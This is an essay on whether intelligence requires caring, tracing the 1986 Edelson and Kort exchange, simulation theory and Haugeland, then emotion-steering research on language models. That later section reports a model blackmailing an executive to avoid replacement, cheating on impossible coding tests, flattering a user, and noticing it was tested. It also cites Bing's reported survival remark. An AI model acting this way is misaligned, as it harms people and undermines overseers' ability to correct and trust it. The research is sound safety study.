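# Can a Machine That Cares About Nothing Be Intelligent? The 1986 Question of Intelligence, Caring and Wisdom

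## The question as it was asked in 1986

Philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whether a machine can be intelligent without caring about anything. A program can plan a route or win a game of chess without, as far as anyone can tell, minding how things turn out. Some philosophers and scientists think that such a program lacks something intelligence needs, and so will never properly understand people or choose well. Others think that solving problems is separate from caring about them, and that a machine could become extremely good at solving problems while caring about nothing.

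Thomas Edelson put the question most bluntly in a paper he gave at an American AI conference in August 1986, when companies had just begun to sell AI in quantity.

### The conference and the boom

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its first conference at Stanford in summer 1980. About 800 researchers came, and Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *AAAI-86*, remembered heated technical discussions from the floor. The fifth conference, held in Philadelphia from 11 to 15 August 1986, drew some 5,100 people. Stone (1987), in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, reported 110 exhibitors across 80,000 square feet. He thought commercialisation had increased dramatically since the previous year and the hype had, if anything, gone down.

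As the conference grew, researchers complained that the sessions had become too big for informal discussion, and people interested in applications complained that they had become too arcane to be useful. The association considered holding two separate conferences but instead put the science papers on Monday and Tuesday and the engineering papers on Thursday and Friday. The organisers wrote on the conference page (AAAI, 2023) that they did this because AI was "moving out of the laboratory and into the world". Authors submitted 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984, and the committee accepted 187.

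Much of the artificial intelligence that had left the laboratory consisted of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. William Chace's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (1984) explained to a lay audience how people built them. A "knowledge engineer" interviews experts about how they reach their judgements, then writes their answers as a large set of connected rules, called the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, searches those rules when a user enters the facts of a new case.

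The rules could be very simple. A museum display from 1985–86, now in the archive of the Computer History Museum, includes one from a program about farm planters. It has seven conditions, including the type of coulter, the depth control and the press wheels. If all seven hold, the program outputs "John Deere 7100" with a probability of 5 in 10. The rule contains nothing about why press wheels matter or what a farmer stands to lose from a bad planting.

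By 1986 people had tried the method on a wide range of problems. The papers in ML Anthology's *AAAI 1986* include an expert system for harmonising chorales, another for designing alloys, and work on money transfers and on tactical decisions in the air. Two years earlier, Kaplan's *The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence* (1984) had described the press, financiers and entrepreneurs arriving in a once quiet academic community. Some experts were wondering how far to rely on the technology. Friedland, McCune and Shortliffe (1986) sat on a conference panel called *Are AI Systems Ready to Be Trusted in Critical Applications? (Will They Ever Be?)*.

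Many of these programs did some kind of diagnosis, and a diagnosis is right or wrong whatever anyone wants. But advice, such as a recommendation to lend money or to operate, depends on the facts and on how much somebody minds each possible result. Once builders started to talk about automated advisers, they had to think about whose preferences would go into them.

### Edelson's paper and Kort's notes

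Edelson (1986), in *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, asked whether a system could have every kind of cognitive faculty, such as reasoning, without any "affective faculties", such as motives and emotions. He tested this on the hardest case he could find, understanding human feelings, and concluded that a system could do even this without feelings of its own. dblp's *5th AAAI 1986* lists the five-page paper in the science volume under "Cognitive Modeling and Education", among papers on analogy and tutoring programs.

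Barry Kort of AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey attended the conference and recorded his impressions in *Notes on AAAI '86* (Kort, 1986). He dated them 17 August and posted them on 21 August to net.ai, a discussion group on Usenet, the network of public message boards that preceded the web. Most of the post is about the trade show and the state of the technology. Kort reported that the keynote speaker, Herbert Schorr of IBM, said AI was here, was real and worked.

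Kort then turned to philosophy. He wrote that one speaker had chosen the provocative title "Can Machines Be Intelligent If They Don't Give a Damn?" He misquoted the title slightly, which hardly changes its meaning, and gave neither the speaker's name nor the argument. But the context in which he put the title does change its meaning. Edelson was concerned with how a system could understand people who have feelings, while Kort was writing about "automated advisors and agents", which he said "require the introduction of Value Systems". He added that these values might or might not conflict with individual people's preferences, whether for benevolent ethics or hard-nosed business.

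Kort did not argue for the requirement, but it is easy to do so. Suppose one drug is more likely to cure an infection and another is less likely to damage the patient's hearing. Medical facts alone can't settle which is better. Someone also has to decide how much extra risk of death is worth accepting to protect the patient's hearing. A program that recommends one of the drugs relies on some such judgment, even if its programmers never wrote it down.

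He then wrote that AI might be close, but "we have a long way to go before we arrive at Artificial Wisdom". He still thought there was some progress, since people were turning theories of equity and justice into working programs, and he could imagine an unbiased jurisprudence coming out of this work.

A few paragraphs later Kort wrote that "machines are already sapient". He expected sentience to follow soon, and perhaps free will, which he took to be a random number generator coupled with a value system. He thought the first artificial sentient being might appear by the end of the millennium, fourteen years away. "Sapient" comes from the Latin for being wise, so taken literally, his claim contradicts his view that machines were a long way from wisdom. He probably meant only that they could think, which is how he put it in his closing lines. The post is playful and even includes a golem, so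 it would be unfair to hold him to every word. He also had a more sober name for what was on sale in Philadelphia, the "Competent System", which fell somewhat short of world-class expertise but could perform adequately in an office.

The debate consists of only a five-page paper and a conference report with one sentence about the paper's title. As far as the surviving record shows, Edelson and Kort never answered each other. The timing may not have helped. AIList, an electronic mailing list where people discussed AI, had gone quiet while its moderator was on holiday, and Laws (1986), in *AIList Digest V4 #180*, was only starting to clear the backlog on 16 September. Or perhaps the post didn't interest many people. The serious arguments about whether intelligence needs caring come from elsewhere, mostly from people who were not responding to Edelson.

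### Chace and LaChat

Some of those people were writing at about the same time. In an argument about language, the philosopher John Haugeland had already said that computers don't give a damn. *Computers and the nature of man* (Grabiner, 1986) looked at the controversies over AI from a historian's perspective. Two other contributions, both in the association's *AI Magazine*, come close to Kort's remark about wisdom.

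In April 1984 some 1,200 Stanford alumni met in New York for a programme on life in the 21st century. A highlight was an exchange between Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist and leading champion of expert systems, and Chace, who taught English. The magazine reprinted Chace's half. Chace expected his listeners to want a comfortable division of labour in which computers would handle airline schedules and people would keep judgement and "the wisdom of experience". He then read from a newspaper story about a company that was turning this sort of experience into software for uses such as credit decisions and oil-well drilling. The company's owner hoped to preserve the expertise of the one person in every firm whom everybody calls for advice.

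Chace expected AI to imitate even the intellectual techniques that he felt sure it couldn't. He drew the line between calculation and judgement at tasks with no exact specification, such as judging a painting. He did not expect knowledge engineering to enter the courtroom in the foreseeable future, because human judgement is sometimes at its best there. Part of his reason was that people have bodies that get tired and hungry, and know they will die, which shapes what seems important to them. He also warned that "equivalent results will not necessarily mean equivalent processes", so a machine's good answers do not by themselves show that it has a mind like ours.

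Kort, two years later, was hopeful about machine jurisprudence. Michael LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, gives a way to see what divides the two. LaChat taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, and his essay came out in the summer of 1986. He took from the philosopher Roderick Firth a description of the ideal moral judge, who has four characteristics:

- knowledge of all the relevant facts
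- the ability to imagine vividly the feelings and circumstances of everyone involved
- no bias
- no disturbing passions

LaChat thought one could argue that an unemotional machine would be better than a human judge at knowing the facts and setting aside bias and passion. The difficulty was imagining how others feel, which he called a kind of wisdom and thought would certainly involve emotions. He tentatively thought that a machine would probably need feelings as well as reason to decide as a person does, and that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having them.

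LaChat's argument is suggestive but has a gap. He moved quickly from the claim that a judge must know how people feel to the claim that the judge must feel something too, and Edelson rejected that step.

### Six words and a patient

Much of the confusion in these texts comes from words whose meanings blur together, as "sapient" did for Kort. A hypothetical successor to MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, can help distinguish them. The new system reads a patient's record and plans the treatment. The patient is an eighty-four-year-old man with pneumonia and advanced cancer.

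*Competence* is the ability to solve problems or reach set goals, whatever the goals are and whether or not they matter to the system. The program is competent if the drugs and doses it selects clear infections at a high rate. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, in this case lungs free of bacteria. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, so having a goal doesn't show that a system cares about anything.

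*Caring*, or concern, is a state in which outcomes matter to the system itself, not only to its users or designers. If the old man dies, it matters to his daughter and probably to his doctor. The dispute is about whether his death could matter to the program, and whether the program is any worse if it doesn't.

*Understanding* means grasping what words, people or situations mean, not just producing correct responses. If the man tells the nurse "no more needles", the program might replace the injections with tablets, which is a reasonable response to the words. The nurse, who has known him for a month, may see that he is asking to stop treatment. MYCIN had a simpler version of this problem. When researchers tried to teach medical students from its rules, they found that the program contained no account of how the ideas in a rule fitted together, so it could not justify the rule to a student,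 however good its advice was.

*Judgement* is the ability to tell what matters in a particular case and act on it, including knowing when not to follow a rule or goal. The standard plan may be right for nearly everyone with the same bacteria in their lungs but wrong for this man, and it takes judgement to notice that. *Wisdom* is good judgement about ends as well as means, including which ends are worth pursuing and how to weigh them. Here it would cover whether three more weeks of life are worth spending in a hospital bed, and how to weigh them against comfort or his wish to be at home. The boundary between judgement and wisdom isn't sharp, and theorists of wisdom disagree about what else it includes. Even so, a program could be superb at choosing antibiotics and no help in deciding whether to give any.

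### What "require" might mean

"Does intelligence require caring?" sounds like one question. It is at least three:

1. Is caring part of what the word "intelligent" means?
2. Would a system that did not care in fact perform worse?
3. Should we want machines to care?

No experiment can settle the question about meaning. If someone holds that nothing counts as intelligent unless things matter to it, then the treatment program is not intelligent, even if it cures every patient in the hospital. We can ask whether this is a sensible way to use the word and what people lose by using it differently, but someone who uses it this way hasn't predicted anything about what the program will do.

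The question about performance involves predictions, and evidence bears on it. The answer may depend on the task, since caring might be useless for choosing a dose but indispensable for understanding what "no more needles" means. It may also depend on the system. If people who lose their emotions turn out to choose badly, that is a fact about human brains, and applying it to a program built quite differently takes a further argument.

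Kort's claim about advisers belongs under performance, because an adviser with no values has nothing to rank the options by. But having a value system in his sense requires much less than caring. AAAI lists a paper by three Stanford researchers, on using decision theory to justify rules of thumb, among the nominees for the conference's paper prize. To apply decision theory, one gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the best total. A programmer can write into a table that survival counts for ten and hearing for two. The program then has values and uses them, but it may be that nothing matters to it. Anyone who thinks good advice requires more than this has to explain what is missing from the table.

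Whether we should want machines to care is a further question, because a trait can improve a machine and still be a bad thing to build. Edelson called it a relief that his system need not have feelings, since "we might prefer that it didn't". LaChat worried about the machine itself, since a machine that can feel can presumably suffer. He compared building one to a medical experiment that offers its subject no treatment. He judged an attempt to make a self-conscious artificial person immoral on the face of it, though he allowed that it might become legitimate if its makers could guarantee it a decent existence beforehand. He also thought that a moral judge probably needs feelings. Together, these views raise a problem for Kort's unbiased jurisprudence, because a machine fit to serve as a judge might be wrong to build.

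## Understanding people who care without caring oneself

A machine without feelings could understand ours, Edelson thought, because it could contain a model of a person who has them.

Edelson put the argument into the five sentences of his abstract. Laid out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Understanding other people's motives and emotions is a cognitive ability.
2. Humans do it partly by using themselves as models of other people.
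3. So a machine that did it as well as we do would know a great deal about emotions. It would probably also contain a "model human", and the model human would have motives and emotions.
4. The model human's emotions need not show directly in the behaviour of the machine around it.
5. So the machine itself need not have emotions, which Edelson thought a relief.

Edelson did not explain in the abstract how the model human would work or what would keep its emotions out of the machine's behaviour. The example below fills in both, but its details are a reconstruction, not his own.

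### A grieving colleague

Suppose a woman in your office lost her husband three weeks ago. Her manager wants to help and plans to give her largest project to someone else. Will she be grateful?

You could try to answer from rules about grief. A 1986-style expert system might have one rule that recently bereaved people tire easily and another that tired people welcome a lighter load. It would conclude that she will be grateful. If its builders knew that some people throw themselves into work after a death, they could add a rule for that, but they would then need more rules to tell which sort of person she is.

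Or you could put yourself in her place. You imagine the house in the evening, the office as the one place where nothing has changed, and then somebody kindly taking the work away. You may find that you would hate it. So you predict that she will refuse, or accept and be hurt. You didn't need a rule about grief and work to predict this. But you have only learned how somebody like you would react. If she had been trying to get rid of the project for months, you would have to imagine that too.

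Edelson's machine would do something like the second thing, but with a model human in place of itself. It gives the model human the facts of the case, and the model human goes into a state that works like grief and turns the offer down. The machine registers the refusal and advises the manager to ask her before doing anything. The advice depends on that state, but it isn't mournful, and the machine doesn't start refusing projects itself.

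### Do people use themselves as models?

In the same year as Edelson's paper, philosophers began a long argument about his claim that we use ourselves as models. The usual view in cognitive science was that people understand each other by applying a theory, roughly that beliefs and desires cause actions. Most of us use this theory without being able to state it, much as we use grammar. Philosophers call the theory "folk psychology" and the view that we rely on it the "theory theory".

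Robert Gordon's *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism*, both from 1986, offered an alternative. Heal contrasted a "functional strategy" for understanding other people with a "replicative" one, and argued that the replicative one was a much more plausible account of what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* defines the resulting "simulation theory" as the view that we represent other people's mental states by generating similar states in ourselves. It is a loose family of views, and Davies (1994) observed that its supporters are united by their opposition to the theory theory.

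Stich and Nichols (1992) oppose simulation, but they explain the difference clearly in *Folk Psychology*. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. Similarly, someone who wants to predict what a person will do can reason from a theory of psychology, or use their own mind as the model.

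They also explained how this might work. Normally your beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, and its decisions go to the systems that move your body. To simulate somebody, you take the decision-making system "off-line". You feed it the other person's beliefs and desires as pretend inputs and disconnect it from action, so that its decision becomes a prediction. In a passage they quote, Gordon says that the systems that form our emotions can also run on pretend inputs and then produce anticipations of the other person's emotions instead of emotions, which is very close to what Edelson needed.

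Stich and Nichols thought the evidence counted against simulation. They relied heavily on experiments with children by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. A child and another person look into a container and agree that it holds only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moves one nut into an opaque bag while one of them can't see, and tells that one about the move. Four-year-olds who don't see the move work out that the bag holds a chocolate nut. But when the other person doesn't see it, most four-year-olds insist that the other person doesn't know what is in the bag. A child who was simulating should get this right, because she has all the necessary inputs and draws the same inference herself. It looks more as if she hasn't yet learned the part of the theory that people can come to know things by inference.

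If human decision-making has an oddity that hardly anyone knows about, a simulation should still reproduce it, because the predictor's mind has the same oddity. Someone predicting from a theory will miss it. Stich and Nichols also argued that our predictions do depend on what we happen to know about people, which suggests that we use a theory. A defender of simulation can reply that the mistaken predictions came from wrong inputs. For example, someone who has never lost anybody may imagine a grief that is much too mild. This reply is fair, but it can excuse almost any mistaken prediction.

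The children's experiment seems to me the stronger of the two, but it is about who knows what, and Edelson's claim was about feelings.

 

Simulation is easier to believe in when we are looking for the cause of someone's emotion. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) gave the example of seeing someone look frightened without knowing why. We look around for something frightening, using our own capacity for fear to find it. We also adjust for the other person's position. If a rival for an award looks elated in front of a list of winners, we look for her name on it, although our own would please us more.

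Gordon's main argument was that a brain that already plans actions and produces emotions can use itself as a stand-in for other brains, so building a general theory of them would be wasteful. He compared the process to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last one and stores only the differences. On his account, we start by assuming that other people live in the same world of facts, threats and attractions as we do, and we correct that assumption only when it fails.

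People probably use both simulation and theory to understand others. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, had themselves come to think that there were many kinds of simulation and that it wasn't useful to ask whether simulation or theory wins. Edelson had said only that we use ourselves as models "in part", so his premise still holds.

His conclusion from it is shakier. Gordon's economy argument works for a system that resembles the people it is trying to understand. You can use your own capacity for grief to think about the widow, but a machine without emotions has no such capacity. Stich and Nichols noted a similar problem with imagining a plane in a wind tunnel instead of watching a real one, since you have to rely on stored information about how planes behave. Edelson's machine would likewise have to build its model human from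 information about humans, so the model would be a runnable theory of people.

The fact that humans use themselves as models doesn't show that a machine would need a model human. It might manage with a very good theory, in which case Edelson's conclusion follows even more easily. But his opponents could use the same fact to argue that having emotions may be the only practical way to understand them, and that a machine without any would need an impossible amount of information. That would have been a reasonable guess in 1986, when knowledge engineers were writing rules by hand.

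### Whose grief is it?

Suppose that somebody does build the machine, and that it correctly predicts the widow's refusal. Is anything inside it grieving?

The engineer's two methods suggest different answers. A model plane in a wind tunnel has real lift, but the equations on the engineer's notepad describe lift without producing any. It is hard to know which of these a model human resembles.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would say that it can resemble the plane. On this view, grief is roughly the state that a loss causes and that leads to effects such as sleeplessness, withdrawal and clinging to routine. Whatever plays that role is grief, whether in neurons or in a computer. The older identity thesis holds that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on functionalism,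 this seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours can't share our sensations or desires, though some philosophers now think the thesis is less restrictive. If it is that restrictive, the model human only represents grief. Edelson wrote that the model human would possess affective faculties, which puts him nearer to the functionalists.

Even for a functionalist, whether a model of grief contains any grief depends largely on how detailed the model is. A program that stores "sadness: 8" next to the widow's name captures almost nothing of the role grief plays, though it might still correctly predict that she will skip the office party. Edelson's machine had to do as well as we do in every area, which requires a much more detailed model. Functionalists can disagree about how detailed it must be before it contains any grief.

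If there is grief, it belongs to the model human. It is about the model human's husband and leads the model human to refuse the project, whereas the machine has no husband and no project. Edelson was right at least that a machine can contain an emotion without having it, just as a country can be full of grieving people without itself grieving.

Edelson can't easily claim that the model human literally has affective faculties and also be fully relieved of LaChat's worry about building machines that can suffer. If the model human really grieves, then somebody grieves every time the machine makes a prediction about a widow, and the worry applies to that part of the machine even if it doesn't apply to the whole. If nobody grieves, there is no suffering to worry about, but then the model human doesn't literally have affective faculties.

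Humans don't fully separate their model of another person from their own states. Your throat may tighten when you imagine the widow's evenings. Gordon described a similar effect in movement, called "motor contagion", in which watching somebody else move interferes with your own movements, especially when the other person is reaching for a visible goal. He took this as evidence that the brain uses the same resources, at the same time, to plan its own actions and interpret other people's. This sharing lets you simulate someone with little extra machinery, and it also lets their states affect your behaviour.

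### Chatbots as role-players

Edelson's machine was hypothetical, but large language models are similar enough to test part of his argument. Developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An angry customer and a satisfied one write different letters, so a network that somehow registers anger will predict better than one that doesn't. Nobody has to write rules about emotions, because novels, forums and news reports already contain the information that Edelson's machine would have needed.

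Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed thinking of a chatbot built on such a network as playing a part. Hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the network continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. More precisely, they thought, the network maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues. They compared this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never picks an object. Its answers are consistent with one another, but if you ask it to reveal the object several times, it may name a different one each time.

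Shanahan and colleagues called the network and its surrounding software the "simulator" and the characters "simulacra". They argued that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, while a character can appear to have all of them. This is nearly Edelson's distinction between the embedding system and the embedded one. They also used it to explain some alarming conversations in early 2023. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably put its own survival ahead of his. They argued that the training text is full of characters who want to go on living, including science-fiction computers, and that the chatbot was playing one of them.

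Edelson's machine consults the model human and then does something else, such as advising a manager, but a chatbot has no such separate step. It writes what the character would write, and if software connects it to an email account, a threat the character makes arrives in somebody's inbox. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that a user tricked into sending real money would get little comfort from learning that the swindler was only a role.

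They also limited their account to base models, meaning networks straight from training on text, and thought it was unclear how well the account would hold after the further training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant. They offered it as a way of talking about chatbots and took no position on what was going on inside the network, a question researchers have since investigated.

### Emotions inside a language model

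Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that way, without using the word or its synonyms. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was a direction in the space of activations, which they called an emotion vector. The more a new activation points in that direction, the more active the emotion is in that part of the text.

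The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user cheerfully writes that he has taken some Tylenol, his pain is gone and he would like help getting more. The vectors barely change when the dose is 1,000 milligrams, but at 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers, even though the man says he feels great.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for the Assistant, the character it plays for users, as it does for the user, people in stories and two strangers called Person 1 and Person 2. But it keeps one set of representations for whoever is speaking and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the other party in the conversation. This is a little like Gordon's account, in which a mind applies the same coding to itself and to others and then corrects it,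 although the model separates the two sides of a conversation more sharply than his account would suggest.

This is some evidence for Edelson. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the Assistant's, such as a complaint about a useless answer. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply. The two sets of readings hardly correlated (r = 0.11), but the readings just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (r = 0.87). So the model can represent a user's anger without answering angrily.

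But a network may contain a representation that does nothing. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that being able to read an emotion off a model's activations doesn't show that changing those activations would change the text. To test whether it would, researchers "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to its activations as it runs, or subtracting some, and see what it does differently.

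Sofroniew and colleagues did this in two situations where a model might misbehave. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution can, but a shortcut that works only for certain lists will pass the tests. The steering was small, about a twentieth of the usual size of the model's activations.

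| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but when the "loving" vector was increased, the model told him he had a gift. The vectors also shift which tasks the model says it prefers, which bears on whether it has goals it cares about.

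Steering is unlikely to work simply by damaging the model, because opposite pushes in the table have opposite effects, and because the model's reasoning with extra "desperate" could stay calm and methodical while it cheated. In those cases the emotion changed the behaviour without appearing in the words. Extra "happy" and extra "sad" both lowered the rate of blackmail, so the results can't be explained as bad feelings causing bad behaviour. Moderate anger raised the rate, but strong anger lowered it again, partly because the model then told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

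Steering shows what effects the vectors can have when researchers manipulate them, but their influence without intervention is less clear. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail scenario fifty times each. The versions that produced more blackmail also had more "desperate" and less "calm" activity, but the correlation was imperfect. The researchers had to use an early version of the model for these tests because the released one too often detected that it was being tested.

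The effect is probably not peculiar to Claude, since other groups have found similar results in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports emotion directions that stay consistent across layers, datasets and languages, and steering that worked even in Hindi, its weakest language. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from five families. Steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, although the emotions were structured differently from those in the largest models. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered emotions during reasoning and multi-step tasks. Some emotions made the models both more capable and safer, but strengthening an emotion didn't always improve the results.

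### Does the whole machine have the emotion?

These experiments show that in at least one widely used kind of machine, the emotions of the embedded character change what the whole system does. They do not refute Edelson, who claimed only that the model human's emotions need not show directly in the machine's behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the emotion vectors come from machinery for simulating characters, which the network acquired by learning to predict human text. They don't think this is a reason to dismiss the vectors, because the model does all its work by playing the Assistant, so anything that influences that character affects what the model does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

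The blackmail transcripts show how close the two uses are. The "desperate" vector first rises when the model reads the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep his affair quiet. This is the kind of understanding of other people that Edelson had in mind. The vector rises again soon after, when the Assistant works out that it has seven minutes left and decides to threaten the executive.

Whether this gives the whole system affective faculties depends on how one defines emotion. If an emotion is whatever influences behaviour as desperation influences ours, the system has something close to one. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no sign of a lasting mood. A widow who reads a cheerful sentence is still sad while she reads it, whereas the vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the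 next stretch of text. The researchers tried to train a detector for a character's underlying emotional state, which did well on their test dialogues but responded most to passages with little emotion in ordinary documents. The model might track such a state in some other way, since it can still use earlier text. But there is no evidence here that being replaced matters to the model itself, which is what caring would require.

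Someone who shared Edelson's preference could still try to build the machine he described. One network would predict how the widow will react to the news, and a separate program, with no emotion vectors in it, would decide what to tell her manager. In an assistant like Claude, the same network does both jobs.

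## Whether understanding language requires something at stake

Edelson treated understanding as a cognitive ability that a system could have without motives or emotions of its own. John Haugeland, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, had already denied that a system could understand language without them. In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

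Haugeland thought language was a good test of intelligence in general, because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, a machine passes his test if a text enables it to answer the questions that competent people could answer from the same text.

### Four kinds of holism

Much of the essay is about "holism", by which Haugeland meant that you can't understand what somebody says just by adding up its words. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses it for the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. Haugeland was more interested in what a reader has to bring to a text, and he described four kinds of holism, the last of which requires the most of the reader.

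*Holism of intentional interpretation* applies to any behaviour that we interpret as meaningful. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, gives the example of a strange object that somebody claims is playing chess. To defend the claim, they would have to specify what counts as the object's inputs and outputs, give a reliable way of translating the outputs into chess moves, and get a sceptic to play against it. The sceptic has to judge the game as a whole, because an output makes sense as a queen move only if earlier outputs were a certain knight move and a certain bishop move. The rules of chess stay the same throughout, which makes this the easiest kind of holism for a machine.

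*Common-sense holism* is harder because nobody can list the relevant knowledge beforehand. Haugeland's example was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, but we know that people put dripping coats in bathtubs. In Pagondiotis's 2006 interview with him, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland used an older example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen." Boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so we take the pen to be a playpen. But if the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box might be small enough to fit in a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens and still be unable to identify size as relevant.

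*Situation holism* involves working out what is going on in a whole episode. In one story, a man called Khoja looks into a well one evening, sees the moon there and fetches a hook on a rope to get it out. The hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose, falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, so to make sense of the ending, the reader has to infer one and keep track of what Khoja wrongly believes. Haugeland pointed out that mystery novels rely on the same skill, because only the overall plot determines which words need careful handling.

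A clever enough reader could presumably do all of this without caring about Khoja or the moon. Haugeland used the term *existential holism* for what such a reader would still lack.

### The rat, the devil and the snake

A friend of Haugeland's kept a white rat that usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly lowered her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

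German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. He also argued that a being can experience embarrassment only if it has a sense of itself that matters to it and can be awkwardly compromised, and that computers have no such sense.

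He told two other stories. In one, Ralph asks Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful got thrown out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns. Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. To get the joke, you have to see that Lucifer is passing off a catastrophic betrayal as a small slip. Haugeland thought we see this because we have felt guilty ourselves and been tempted to play down what we did.

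The other is a fable of Aesop's. A snake kills a farmer's son who stepped on it, the farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake bites his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they forget what happened. The snake refuses, since the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail.

Haugeland concluded from examples like these that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that "only such a being can read". He thought this applied to any text that means anything in the familiar sense. He saw no difference in kind between plain English and jokes or fables, so he rejected the reply he expected, that machines could start with plain English and leave the more advanced material for later. He thought ordinary conversation is as full of life as literature, except in a few narrow domains such as chess or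 airline reservations.

He seems right about ordinary conversation. If a colleague tells you "That email went to the whole department", she is telling you about a mailing list, but also that forty people have read what you wrote about your boss. Someone who misses the second part has missed her point, even though the sentence contains no emotional words.

The weaker step in Haugeland's argument is from appreciating embarrassment to being able to feel it. To choose the German word, a translator has to recognise that undressing in public embarrasses people and that the woman did it anyway to save her rat. The example shows that the translator needs this knowledge, but not that getting it requires having a self-image to protect. LaChat's account of the ideal judge has a similar gap.

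### Ego involvement and responsibility

Haugeland returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), whose last chapter is called "Real People", and now used the term "ego involvement". According to Edelson's critical reply to the book, *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), Haugeland predicted that no system would understand discourse about people unless it shared their ego involvement. This is narrower than his 1979 claim, which covered every meaningful text. It's also more plausible, since understanding a text such as a dishwasher manual doesn't seem to require ego involvement.

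Edelson had two objections. The first was that Haugeland hadn't established that a system must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand it. The second, which repeated Edelson's 1986 argument, was that even if a system must simulate ego involvement, it can do so without having it. The second objection now looks more useful, because it applies whether or not a machine contains anything like a model of a human.

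In his later work Haugeland relied less on stories and asked how anything can be about anything else. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality, and he divided it into derivative and original. A thermometer reading is about a patient's temperature, but only because people use thermometers that way, so its intentionality is derivative. If all intentionality were derivative, there would be nothing to derive it from, so some of it must be original.

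Haugeland told Pagondiotis that this comes down to being able to get things wrong, in a way that depends on the things themselves. His example was science, where a careful experiment may produce a result that a theory rules out. That counts as a problem only if somebody minds. A person who "didn't give a damn about such internal conflicts couldn't possibly be a scientist", he said. Scientists usually respond by redoing the experiment or adjusting the theory. Occasionally nothing works, and they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole framework in which they made their careers. Haugeland thought that original intentionality of the human kind also requires this deeper responsibility, at least in some people some of the time.

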